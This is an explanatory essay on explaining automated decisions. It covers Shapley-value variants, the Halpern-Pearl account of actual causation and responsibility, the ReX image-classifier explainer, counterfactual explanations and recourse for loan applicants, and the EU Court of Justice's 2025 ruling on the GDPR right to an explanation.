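Recent papers tend to treat the versions as answers to different questions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends interventional values for debugging a model or working out its mechanism, and conditional values for measuring what a feature predicts in the observed data. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) likewise favours conditioning for finding which features carry information about the prediction, rather than what would happen if someone changed them. Karimi places SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple surrogate model around one case, among the methods for asking how a model turns inputs into outputs. The interventional version of SHAP suits that question best.

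An applicant cannot tell from the label "Shapley values" whether the marginal or conditional version was used, though the two address different questions. Two papers from February 2026 even disagree about which version is the norm. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal version as dominant in recent work, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional one standard.

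*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several meanings of zero importance for a feature, and the small model shows how much they can differ. Suppose that the true outcome, like the model's output, always equals x1. Then x2 is irrelevant in the sense that the model's output never depends on it, but it is strongly associated with the outcome. Another test is whether a feature adds any information once we know the others. By that test x2 is irrelevant, but so is x1, the only feature the model uses, because anyone who knows x2 already knows x1.

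Raskutti and colleagues also prove conditions under which different meanings agree. For example, if researchers assign a feature's values at random, the feature is associated with the outcome only if it affects the outcome. In a lender's records, where values aren't assigned at random, a feature can be associated with the outcome without affecting it.

Conditional values can mislead people about causes in the world. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, simulate patients who eat breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. Two patients could both have a reading of 125. One ate 100 grams of carbohydrate, which accounts for the 40 points above 85. The other ate none, so diabetes is a much more likely explanation.

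So among patients with the same reading, a bigger breakfast goes with a lower chance of diabetes, and a high carbohydrate intake gets a negative Shapley value. Someone who interpreted that value causally would conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes, but the two are unrelated in the simulation. The association is an example of collider bias, which occurs when two causes become associated because we look only at cases with the same effect.

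Martin and Haufe avoid giving carbohydrate negative credit by intervening on the other features instead of observing them. If we set the reading to 125 ourselves, it no longer carries any information about breakfast or diabetes, and carbohydrate gets a value of zero. Their method needs a known causal graph, and it explains who has diabetes, not what a model predicts. They report that the causal values of Heskes and colleagues still give carbohydrate negative credit, since those values explain the model. Both results can be right, because a good model should lower its estimate when a big breakfast is added to the patient's data, even though the breakfast did nothing to prevent diabetes.

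Choosing the right version doesn't guarantee a stable answer. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The result also applies to conditional values when two features have equal effects and matching positions in the causal graph. In a simulation with two such features, their order flipped about half the time, and switching to the SHAP software's interventional setting did not help.

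### What people read into the numbers

Even a correct attribution can mislead readers who take it to show how changing a feature would change the decision. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without machine learning training about an AI model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. All nine could tell from a chart of SHAP values which features mattered most for an applicant. But four also thought the chart showed what would happen if a feature increased. One reasoned that features with negative contributions must have low values and need raising. That would be right for a low income, but a large debt can also contribute negatively, and raising it would hurt the application.

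The researchers then ran an online study with 316 participants. Half saw SHAP charts, and the other half saw curves of how the score changes as one feature varies. Each half was split into three groups. A control group got only the explanation and a short note about what it showed. A second group could also question a chatbot, which pointed out when the explanation could not answer a question, and why. For the third group, the chatbot also supplied a different explanation that could. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot, and could always choose "cannot tell from this explanation".

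Six of the ten questions could not be answered from the SHAP charts. They were about whether raising a feature would raise the score, what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50, and whether a feature was the most important one for all applicants. The control group recognised 28.7% of these questions as unanswerable. People whose chatbot explained the charts' limits recognised 49.7%, and those who also got a suitable explanation recognised 65.7%.

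Accuracy on the questions that the chart could answer was also higher with the full chatbot (80.4%) than in the control group (67.6%). This suggests that people had learned to tell which questions the chart could answer, rather than simply to choose "cannot tell" more often. Extra practice could explain some of the gain over the control group, which had no chatbot and finished about six minutes sooner, but not much of the difference between the two chatbot groups, which took almost the same time.

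The first two kinds of question are causal, but only about how the model's score would respond to a change. None of the questions was about causes in the world, such as whether missed payments had led to an applicant's debts. The study therefore doesn't measure how often people make the breakfast mistake, or whether the chatbot would correct it. People who misjudge what a chart shows about the model may well misjudge what it shows about the world too, but this would need to be tested.

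The version of Shapley value also affects how people feel about an explanation. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. None of the versions reliably made their decisions more accurate. The odds of reporting higher confidence were 58% higher with conditional values than with no explanation. Participants were most likely to call an explanation clear when it came from a version that fills in each missing feature separately, ignoring all relationships between features.

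Heskes and colleagues hoped that causal values would suit human intuition better, and called for user studies to test this. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues left out causal values because the assumptions these values require often don't fit systems that must respond within milliseconds.

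## How can the cause of a single decision be found?

Feature attributions divide credit among all the inputs to a decision. Courts often use a simpler test, asking whether the outcome would have happened but for a particular event. In the loan example, the applicant's income of 30 passes this but-for test, because the lender would have approved the same applicant at an income of 34. The low income is therefore an actual cause, meaning an event that caused a particular outcome in a particular case. The claim "low incomes lead to refusals" instead describes a general tendency.

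The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the decision. Suppose the lender also refuses anyone who has missed a payment in the past year, and the applicant, who scores 90, has missed one. If the applicant had scored 100, the lender would still have refused because of the missed payment, and if the applicant had not missed a payment, the lender would still have refused because of the score. By the but-for test, neither the score nor the missed payment caused the refusal, which is absurd.

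### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causality in 2001 to deal with such cases, and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015) simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. The definition applies the but-for test while holding some of the other facts fixed.

Below, M is a structural causal model, u gives the values of the outside factors in this case, and φ is the outcome. The candidate cause, X = x, can be one event or several together. The sign ⊨ means that what follows is true in that model and case, ¬φ means that φ does not happen, and [X ← x′] is the intervention do(X = x′).

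| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| AC1 | The cause and the outcome both happened. | (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) and (M, u) ⊨ φ |
| AC2 | If the cause had been different, while some set of other facts (possibly none) stayed as they were, the outcome would not have happened. | (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, for some x′ and some set of variables W whose actual values are w |
| AC3 | The cause contains nothing unnecessary. | No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2 |

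The low score alone fails AC2, because if we change it and hold the missed payment at its actual value, the lender still refuses. The missed payment alone fails for the same reason. But if we change both, the lender approves, so the pair is an actual cause. Halpern calls each member part of a cause.

AC3, the minimality condition, excludes irrelevant facts. Suppose the applicant applied on a Tuesday. Changing the score, the payment record and the day would also have led to approval, so the three facts together satisfy AC1 and AC2. They fail AC3 because the score and the payment record satisfy those two conditions without the day. The pair would also fail AC3 if the lender refused only people with both problems. Fixing either one would then lead to approval, so each would be a cause by itself.

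Holding facts in place matters most when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have broken without her throw. To apply the definition, we include variables for whether each rock hits the intact bottle. If we hold in place the fact that Billy's rock did not hit it and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle still shatters without it, whichever facts we hold in place.

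Lending software can work the same way. Suppose an applicant has a missed payment and a low score, and the software checks payments first and stops as soon as it finds a missed one. Then the missed payment caused the refusal and the low score did not, because the software never checked the score. Finding this cause is different from finding what would reverse the decision, since an applicant who cleared up only the payment record and reapplied would be refused again because of the score.

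The answer also depends on which variables we include. If we leave out the two checks and keep only the score, the payment record and the decision, this software looks the same as software that always runs both checks, and the cause is again the score and payment record together. Anyone who can only submit applications and read the decisions can't tell the two programs apart, because both refuse the same people.

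The earlier versions of the definition allowed us to imagine, within limits, that other variables had different values. The low score then counts as a cause by itself, since it would have been decisive if there had been no missed payment. But this freedom has odd results. Halpern repeats an example from Livengood in which candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. B's two voters are not causes of A's victory, as one would hope, but they become causes if we add a third candidate, C, who gets no votes. We can then imagine that eight of A's voters had chosen C, which makes the result 9–2–8, and one B voter switching to C would produce a tie. Under the 2015 version, B's voters are not causes, and any eight of A's voters together are. Halpern knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one, and thinks the most anyone can show is that a definition is useful.

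### Degrees of responsibility

These definitions sort events into causes and non-causes, but some causes matter more than others. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore give each cause a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the event pass the but-for test. An event that is not a cause gets 0.

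An image classifier, a model that assigns labels to pictures, might label a photo "cat" if it detects pointed ears or whiskers. In a photo with both, removing only the ears leaves the label unchanged. If we remove the whiskers first, the ears become decisive. That takes one change, so k is 1 and the ears have a responsibility of 1/2. The same goes for the whiskers. If the classifier needed both ears and whiskers, each would already be decisive, so k would be 0 and each would have a responsibility of 1.

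Shapley values miss this difference. If we treat an unknown pattern as absent, each pattern gets half the credit in both classifiers.

In Chockler and Halpern's example, a candidate wins an election 11–0, so no single vote is decisive. A vote would become decisive if five other voters switched sides, making the result 6–5, so k is 5 and each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six voters for the winner has a responsibility of 1. The same arithmetic applies to AI systems that combine the votes of several models. Unlike Shapley values, degrees of responsibility do not have to add up to a fixed total.

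Responsibility in this sense does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the responsibility a person should expect to have, given what they know. For example, if ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, that marksman has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the other nine have 0. If nobody knows which marksman has the live bullets, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

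### From a cause to an explanation

A cause concerns a single case as it happened, but in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) require an explanation to hold across a chosen set of situations, K. For X = x to explain φ, setting X to x must produce φ in every situation in K. X = x and φ must occur together in at least one of these situations, and wherever they do, some part of X = x must belong to an actual cause of φ. X must also contain nothing unnecessary.

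For an image classifier, the situations are images. K might consist of a photo of a cat and every partly covered version of that photo. An explanation of the label "cat" is a set of pixels that is enough for the label however much of the rest we cover. If any pixel were removed from the set, it would no longer be enough. Chockler and Halpern prove that we don't have to check separately for actual causes if some image would get a different label and changing one pixel does not change the others.

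That last assumption may sound wrong, since neighbouring pixels in a photo are related. Chockler and Halpern themselves suspect that some pixels are causally connected, and want researchers to study this. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) defend the assumption because covering part of a picture does not change the rest. This seems right for questions about the classifier, as it did for the numbers on a loan form.

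### How ReX searches for an explanation

Chockler and colleagues, whose paper's journal version appeared in June 2026, built a tool called ReX to look for these explanations. It uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works even when the weights are secret. To simplify the task, it looks for pixels that are enough when everything else is covered, rather than trying every partial covering.

1. ReX divides the image at random into four rectangles.
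2. It covers different combinations of rectangles with a fixed value, usually 0, and runs the classifier on each result. There are 15 ways to leave at least one rectangle visible. One of them is the whole image, so 14 remain to test.
3. It scores each rectangle by the smallest set of visible rectangles that includes it and keeps the label with none to spare. A rectangle that is enough by itself scores 1. If the classifier needs two, each scores 1/2.
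4. It divides the high-scoring rectangles into four and repeats the process. When two rectangles work only as a pair, it leaves one fully visible while dividing the other, and then swaps them. It stops when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four score the same.
5. It starts again from a new random division, 20 times in all, because an unlucky first cut can go straight through the important object. It shares each rectangle's score among its pixels and averages the results.
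6. It ranks the pixels by score and uncovers them in that order on a fully covered image, until the classifier gives the original label.

In one of the paper's examples, a person stands in front of the middle of a bus, and the classifier still outputs "bus". The map of scores is crude after one round. With more rounds, two peaks appear on either side of the person, and by the hundredth round the rear tyre has the highest scores. The rear tyre alone is enough for the classifier to output "bus", but the front tyre is enough only when combined with a sliver of the rear one.

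The scores in step 3 are also called responsibility, but ReX calculates them in the opposite direction from the original measure. ReX starts from a covered image and counts the parts needed to get the label, whereas the original measure starts from the full image and counts the changes needed before a part becomes decisive. The table compares the two measures for the photo with ears and whiskers.

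| | Either pattern is enough | The classifier needs both |
|---|---|---|
| But-for causes | None | Ears; whiskers |
| Actual causes (2015 version) | The pair | Ears; whiskers |
| Original degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| ReX's score | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Minimal sufficient explanation | Ears alone, or whiskers alone | The pair |

*You Only Explain Once* (2023) describes ReX's scores in the same way, giving each part 1/5 when the classifier needs five parts. Chockler and colleagues' formal definition and examples use the size of the smallest sufficient set, but their pseudocode counts covered parts, which is closer to the original measure.

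### How small the explanations are

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with other methods on three image classifiers. The other methods included Grad-CAM, which reads the network's internal signals, and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. Most of them only rank pixels, so the researchers applied step 6 to every ranking and measured how much of the image that step had to uncover. These are the averages for photos from ImageNet, a standard collection.

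| Classifier | ReX | Grad-CAM | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 3.3% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 66.9% |
| ConvNext | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.9% | 43.6% |
| ViT | 16.9% | 62.8% | 22.5% | 54.8% |

ReX took about six seconds per image and Grad-CAM about four, including the uncovering step.

ReX is designed to find small explanations, so comparing its explanations with outlines that people had drawn around the objects is a useful second test. For ResNet50 on one collection of photos, 64% of ReX's explanation fell inside the outlines, against 32% for Grad-CAM. On another, Grad-CAM did slightly better, with 67% against 62%. Neither result shows which method is more faithful, since a classifier may actually be using the background. The size of an explanation depends on the classifier as well as the method. ReX's explanations for ViT were about five times as large as those for ResNet50, probably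 because ViT needs more of a photo to give the same label.

Chockler and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Blake and others on brain scans. LIME did badly because it relies on another program to divide the image into regions, and those regions had no medical meaning. ReX, which makes its own divisions, performed well.

### What covering the pixels can hide

ReX can give different explanations for the same classifier and photo, depending on what it covers the pixels with. Suppose a classifier outputs "night" when the average brightness of a photo is below 0.5, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and our photo has 100 pixels, all with a brightness of 0.2. If we cover the pixels in black, the classifier already outputs "night" for the fully covered image, so the minimal explanation contains no pixels. If we cover them in mid-grey (0.5), uncovering any one pixel is enough to bring the average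 just below 0.5. If we cover them in white, we need to uncover 63.

This is another form of the problem Shapley values face in filling in missing inputs. It can also affect tests of the method. Chockler and colleagues added patches to photos without changing the label, and found that 97% of ReX's explanation for ResNet50 lay outside the patches. That is a good result, but it is easier to get if the patches are the same colour as the mask, because covering them then changes nothing.

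According to *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), virtually every covered image that ReX creates is also unlike anything the classifier learned from. Chockler and colleagues point out that real photos often contain objects that block the view. That is a fair defence of covering a quarter of a photo, but a weaker one of covering 97% of it.

Classifiers do seem to behave differently on such images. As the researchers uncovered pixels in ReX's order on one collection, ResNet50's average confidence in its label was 1.22 times its confidence on the whole photo. Chockler and colleagues interpret this to mean that the pixels uncovered last count against the label. The classifier could also be overconfident about strange images, and the measurement can't distinguish between these explanations.

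### One decision, many explanations

In the grey version of the "night" example, any one of the 100 pixels is a minimal explanation. In the white version, any 63 pixels form one, and there are more than a billion billion billion ways to choose them. Real photos have several explanations too. Chockler and Halpern suggest that a cat's ears and nose might be enough for the label, or its tail and hind paws, or its front paws and fur. ReX found four separate explanations for one photo of a starfish. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) is about finding such sets.

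A person who sees only one of several sufficient explanations can draw the wrong conclusion. If a doctor learns that a smudge on the lens was enough for the label "tumour", she may dismiss the label, although a different part of the scan would have been enough without the smudge. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) also uses "complete explanations". The pixels in a complete explanation are enough for the label by themselves, and covering them in the original image changes the label. In the photo where either the ears or the whiskers are enough, the complete explanation is both. A complete explanation tells the doctor more but is usually larger.

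Finding even one exact explanation is hard. To confirm that a set of pixels is minimal, we have to rule out every smaller set inside it, and 30 pixels already have more than a billion subsets. Covering each of the 30 in turn isn't enough, because uncovering more pixels can sometimes remove a label. Chockler and colleagues prove that the task is co-NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and finding one would also give fast methods for many other problems long thought to be hard. ReX is more practical because the number of times it has to run the classifier grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. The tradeoff is that its explanations, though always enough for the label, may include unnecessary pixels.

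### Absent tumours and the word "no"

If the classifier correctly labels a blank scan "no tumour", the minimal explanation of that label for any healthy scan is again the empty set, which doesn't help a doctor.

Chockler and Halpern think their definition can do better if the situations are chosen carefully. Tumours are rare, so in a typical collection of scans almost any pixel is found with the label "no tumour", and a single pixel could pass as a good explanation. They suggest using scans of patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring the explanation to hold with a probability very close to 1. The explanation would then have to include pixels from all the likely sites. Another suggestion is an explanation made up of healthy pixels spaced so closely that the smallest possible tumour could not fit between them.

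Kelly and colleagues instead look for a small change that would turn "no tumour" into "tumour". For each scan with a negative label, they find the most similar scan with a positive one and take the pixel values from its ReX explanation. They then gradually shift a small patch of the negative scan towards those values until the label changes, trying a bigger patch if it doesn't. They tested the method on 560 brain images and 277 images of skin lesions, and report that it changed the classifiers' labels while altering the images less than methods that use image-generating AI. One scan contained a real tumour that the classifier had missed, and the altered version shows how small a change would have corrected the label. The altered scans need not look medically realistic, because the aim is to audit the classifier, and a meaningless smudge that produces a diagnosis reveals a fault in it.

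Decisions about text are even harder to explain than decisions about images. In Chen's (2024) interview *Explaining AI with the help of philosophy*, Chockler explained that a photo of a cat is still a photo of a cat when the background is covered, but covering a single "no" can reverse the meaning of a text. The but-for test correctly identifies "no" as decisive. Looking for a sufficient set of words is riskier. Suppose a doctor's note reads "No fever. The patient was worried about cancer, but the scan was clear", and a classifier labels it "no cancer". The words "no" and "cancer" might be enough for that label, but they come from different sentences and together form a phrase the doctor never wrote.

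### Simplicity inside the definition of a cause

The minimality condition already gives the Halpern-Pearl definition a small preference for simplicity. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) gives simplicity a much larger role. Beckers argues that we are often unsure of our causal model, which may be only the simplest one that fits our observations and experiments, so we should also consider models close to it.

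Beckers measures the simplicity of a causal model in two ways. One model is structurally simpler than another if we can get it by deleting links so that fewer variables affect one another, directly or indirectly. A model is also simpler if it allows fewer possible outcomes. These measures conflict because deleting a link leaves some of what it determined undetermined, so the model has to allow more outcomes. Beckers rules out a model only if another model that fits the data is simpler by one measure and at least as simple by the other. The remaining models become less plausible as we delete more links.

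On this account, an event is an actual cause if the outcome might have been different without it, either in the original model or in a permitted simplification. In the story of the rocks, we can delete the link between Billy's rock hitting and the bottle breaking. The bottle then breaks if Suzy's rock hits it, and otherwise may or may not break. Without Suzy's throw, it might not have broken, so her throw is a cause. We can't make Billy's throw a cause by deleting the link from Suzy's rock instead, because the remaining links must still account for what happened, and Billy's rock never hit the bottle.

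The definition also differs from Halpern's on the photo with ears and whiskers. If we delete the link from the whiskers to the label, the ears still account for "cat", and without them the label might have been different. The ears are therefore a cause by themselves, and so are the whiskers. Under Halpern's 2015 version, only the pair is a cause.

If Beckers is right, which events count as causes depends on which simplifications we permit, so we can't first find the causes of a decision and then choose separately how simple the account should be. Someone who measured simplicity differently could reach a different verdict. But the definition doesn't support the idea that simpler causal models are more likely to be true. Beckers treats each deleted link as a drawback, and the simplified model of the rocks is false because it omits the fact that Billy would have hit the bottle.

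Uncertainty is also a better reason for simplifying a model of applicants' lives than a model of the lender's software. An engineer who can read the code knows whether a second check would have refused the applicant if the first had not. The engineer may still leave out the second check when naming the cause of the refusal, but for a reason other than uncertainty about the software.

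## When does a counterfactual explanation tell someone what to do?

Someone who knows why they were refused a loan may still not know how to get one. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a person's data that would have led the AI to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the example of someone who was refused a loan with an annual income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. They hoped that such explanations would help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one next time, without anyone having to describe the inside of the model.

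### Finding the nearest approval

Many different changes could turn a refusal into an approval, so Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest one. For a person with data x, they search for new data x′ that solve this problem:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the new data and y′ is the output we want, so the first term is zero when the new data produce exactly that output. The second term, d, is the distance between the new data and the original. The software solves the problem repeatedly, raising the weight λ each time, until the output is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance:

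d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum runs over the features, k. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is how far a typical person is from the median on that feature. Dividing by it puts features with different units on a common scale.

In the loan example, the lender approves if 2 × income + savings reaches 100, and the applicant has an income of 30 and savings of 30, in thousands. Suppose both features have a MAD of 10. Raising income by 5 with savings held fixed brings the score from 90 to 100, at a distance of 0.5. Raising savings by 10 also works, but at a distance of 1, and making half of each change gives a distance of 0.75. The explanation is therefore "If your income had been 35, we would have approved your loan."

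If we square each term of the distance before adding, the answer changes. Raising income alone now gives a distance of 0.25, while raising income by 4 and savings by 2 gives only 0.2. Small changes add very little to the squared distance, so spreading the change over many features makes the total smaller. Without squaring, each extra thousand adds as much distance as the first, so the total is smallest when we change only the feature that gains the most points per unit of distance.

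The unsquared distance therefore makes the search favour simple explanations that mention few features, which Wachter and colleagues wanted because people can grasp them more easily. The distance doesn't measure how hard the changes are to make. It also depends on how each feature is scaled. If savings had a MAD of 40, the extra 10 in savings would add only 0.25 to the distance, and the explanation would mention savings instead of income.

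Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One white student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With squared distances and no adjustment for scale, the student would have needed a grade average of 8.4 for the network to predict an average first-year grade, although American grade averages normally stop at about 4. With the MAD-weighted distance, the student would have needed an exam score of 34.9 and the same grade average as before.

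For the two Black students in the examples, the explanation also changed their race to white. Nobody can act on that, but it is evidence that the prediction depended on race. If an explanation doesn't change race, race may still have mattered, because the explanation describes only one of the changes that would alter the output. For example, "If your income had been 35" leaves out savings, even though savings count towards the score.

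### From a changed form to a pay rise

Wachter and colleagues hold all the other features constant, which is the right way to find out how the lender's model would treat a different form. But an applicant who gets a pay rise will also save more. Karimi and colleagues therefore look for the set of interventions that would change the decision with the least effort, rather than the smallest change in the data. They use a structural causal model to predict how each intervention would change the person's data.

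This takes the three steps of abduction, action and prediction. When outside factors simply add to a variable, as they do for savings here, the steps fit on one line:

new savings = old savings + 0.5 × new income − 0.5 × old income

Abduction needs no separate calculation, because the old savings already include the 15 that comes from outside factors. The action step raises income by r, and the prediction step calculates the resulting savings and score. Savings become 30 + 0.5r, and the score becomes 2 × (30 + r) + 30 + 0.5r, or 90 + 2.5r. The score reaches 100 when r is 4, with an income of 34 and savings of 32. The explanation that held savings fixed gave a rise of 5, a quarter more than the applicant needs.

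The squared distance also led to an income of 34 and savings of 32, but by coincidence. The lender's rule gives income twice the weight of savings, and in this example savings rise by half as much as income. An applicant would also read that explanation as two separate tasks, when a pay rise alone would increase both income and savings to those amounts.

Ignoring causes can also make advice fail. Suppose the only better-paid job is in an expensive city, and each extra thousand of income takes a thousand off the applicant's savings. Raising income by 5 then gives a score of 70 + 25 = 95, and the lender refuses someone who did what the explanation suggested. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual explanation produces the data it describes only if the features the person changes don't affect other features. In the loan example, savings don't affect any other feature, so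 a gift that brings savings to 40 will work.

Real actions do not always cut a variable off from its usual causes, so Karimi and colleagues also allow interventions that add to a variable's value. Suppose the applicant gets a pay rise of 2 and a gift of 5, and keeps saving as before. Savings reach 30 + 1 + 5 = 36, and the score is 100. If we instead treat the gift as do(savings = 35), we leave out the extra 1 saved from the pay rise, and the score is 99.

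Karimi and colleagues also tried their method on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man whom the model rated as risky, the smallest change to the data that would improve his rating was to be six years older. Their method instead suggested waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. They calculated that this would take 42% less effort. Across 50 people with unfavourable ratings, the ordinary suggestions took on average 39% more effort than the causal ones for one type of model and 65% more for another.

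These figures depend on how the researchers measured effort: they divided each change by the feature's range and added up the results. Someone who needs the whole loan might prefer to wait. The researchers also estimated the causal equations from the data and used the same equations to predict the actions' effects, so the experiment can't show whether real applicants would succeed.

### An uncertain world and a changing lender

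Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true structural equations. They aim instead for actions that will probably work. For example, an adviser might be unsure how a pay rise would affect the applicant's savings:

| Effect of each extra thousand of income on savings | Adviser's probability | Pay rise needed |
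|---|---|---|
| Adds five hundred | 75% | 4 |
| None | 20% | 5 |
| Takes away a thousand | 5% | 10 |

A rise of 4 has a 75% chance of being enough, and a rise of 5 has a 95% chance. An applicant would need a rise of 10 to be certain, and few would think that worth the trouble.

One of the two methods in the 2020 paper averages over possible equations in roughly this way. The other makes no assumptions about the equations and estimates the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant. Both gave more reliable recommendations than methods that ignored the uncertainty. But an action that works on average for similar people may still fail for the applicant.

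All of these calculations assume that the lender keeps the same rule. Suppose the lender retrains its model while the applicant is working towards an income of 34, and the pass mark rises to 105. A score of 100 is no longer enough, and the applicant now needs an income of 36. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) is about advice that goes out of date.

The applicant changes over time too. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a loan applicant who assumes that her explanation will still hold when she is two years older, which may be false if the model is complex. An applicant may also assume that if an income of 35 is enough, 40 must be enough too, which is true of the rule in our example but not of every model. The lender can check both assumptions by querying its model before sending the explanation. The lender could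 also promise to honour the explanation for a year, though it would bear the cost if new data showed that such applicants often fail to repay.

### Baron's objection

The philosopher Samuel Baron doubts that counterfactual explanations give people causal understanding. According to Karimi, Baron (2023) criticises existing methods for lacking causal grounding, which leads to spurious correlations and incomplete explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) cites the same work for the more favourable point that, under certain conditions, these explanations do capture what made the difference to a decision.

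The two descriptions are compatible. If we change the income on a form and leave everything else alone, we have intervened on the model's input in the sense James Woodward's account requires. So "If your income had been 35, we would have approved your loan" identifies something that made a difference to the lender's model.

A single counterfactual is incomplete because it gives only one point on the relationship between the inputs and the decision. The applicant can't tell whether an income of 33 would be enough with savings of 34. (It would, since 2 × 33 + 34 = 100.) Woodward's account also requires a generalisation, such as "Each extra thousand of income adds two points, each extra thousand of savings adds one, and you are ten points short." This is only a little longer, and the applicant can use it to check any combination of income and savings. For a neural network with hundreds of inputs,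 there may be no generalisation this short.

Spurious correlations cause a different problem. Suppose people with expensive phones have repaid loans more often, and the lender's model has learned to use phone brand. "If you had owned a different phone, we would have approved your loan" might be true of the model, but buying the phone would not make anyone better able to repay. It might also stop helping people get approved once many had tried it and the lender had retrained the model.

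Baron now leads a project to develop an alternative based on Woodward's theory, which philosophers call interventionism. The University of Melbourne's *An Interventionist Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence* presents this theory as designed to give the causal understanding that counterfactuals lack. According to the University of Melbourne's *An interventionist approach to explainable AI*, the team will ask people online to rate how helpful, trustworthy, informative and understandable both kinds of explanation are. The project descriptions give no results. Ratings would show which kind people prefer, but to find out which gives more causal understanding, the team would also need to test what people can work out from each.

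### Few changes or feasible changes

The shortest explanation often requires one large change when several small ones would be easier. An applicant who can't get a pay rise of 4 might manage a rise of 2 and an extra 5 in savings. A search that penalises the number of changes will tend to miss this option because it changes two features instead of one.

The number of features an explanation changes is also a poor measure of how many actions a person would need to take. Karimi and colleagues point out that finding a better-paid job can change both a person's income and their length of employment. If the lender marks people down for having just started a job, "If your income had been 35" is misleadingly short, because changing jobs, the most obvious way to reach that income, would also count against them.

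Advice should never include features that a person can't change, such as race. A credit score can change, but only through other things a person does, such as paying off debts, so "raise your credit score" leaves out how to do it. Karimi and colleagues also distinguish feasible suggestions from plausible ones. Raising the score is plausible if the lender's records contain many people who resemble the applicant but have a better score, even though the applicant still can't change the score directly.

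Marharyta Domnich developed a method called CoDiCE (Coherent Directional Counterfactual Explainer) for a doctoral thesis at the University of Tartu in Estonia. The method is meant to produce suggestions that people can carry out and that fit how they think about cause and effect. CoDiCE measures distance along chains of similar cases in the data, so a suggestion counts as near if many short steps between real cases lead to it. With a complicated model, an ordinary search might suggest earning 8 more and saving 5 less, which would puzzle anyone who knows that savings help. CoDiCE would tend to avoid such suggestions because it favors changes that would each help on their own.

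ERR Novaator's *Doktoritöö*, an article from Estonia's public broadcaster, reports that CoDiCE consistently did better than several established methods and gave more realistic suggestions. CoDiCE doesn't need a causal model, so it is easier to use than the method of Karimi and colleagues. But similar cases are only a rough guide to what one person can do. For example, even if the records include people of every age from 30 to 50, the applicant can't be 50 next year.

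### What the Court of Justice requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues wrote that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles thought the question was misframed because the regulation's rights together required explanation in practice.

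On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of how an automated process worked and of its result. The case concerned CK, a customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

The Court relied partly on differences between the language versions of the regulation, which describe the required information as "useful" in Dutch, "relevant" in Romanian and "significant" in Spanish. It treated these meanings as complementary. It also considered the purpose of the right to this information, reasoning that people's rights to express their view on an automated decision and to contest it cannot be fully effective if they don't understand the reasons for the decision.

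This is why the Court accepts neither a complex formula nor a description of every computational step. It also said that a complex system doesn't excuse a firm from this duty, and that the person must be able to understand which of their data the firm used. If Dun & Bradstreet's actual profiling of CK differed from the favourable result it sent her, it must explain the difference. If a firm believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give it to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

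The Court said only that the Vienna court "could" find a counterfactual explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible, so the Vienna court has to decide whether one is enough in this case. An explanation that mentioned only one feature might fall short, because CK would not learn from it which other data the firm had used.

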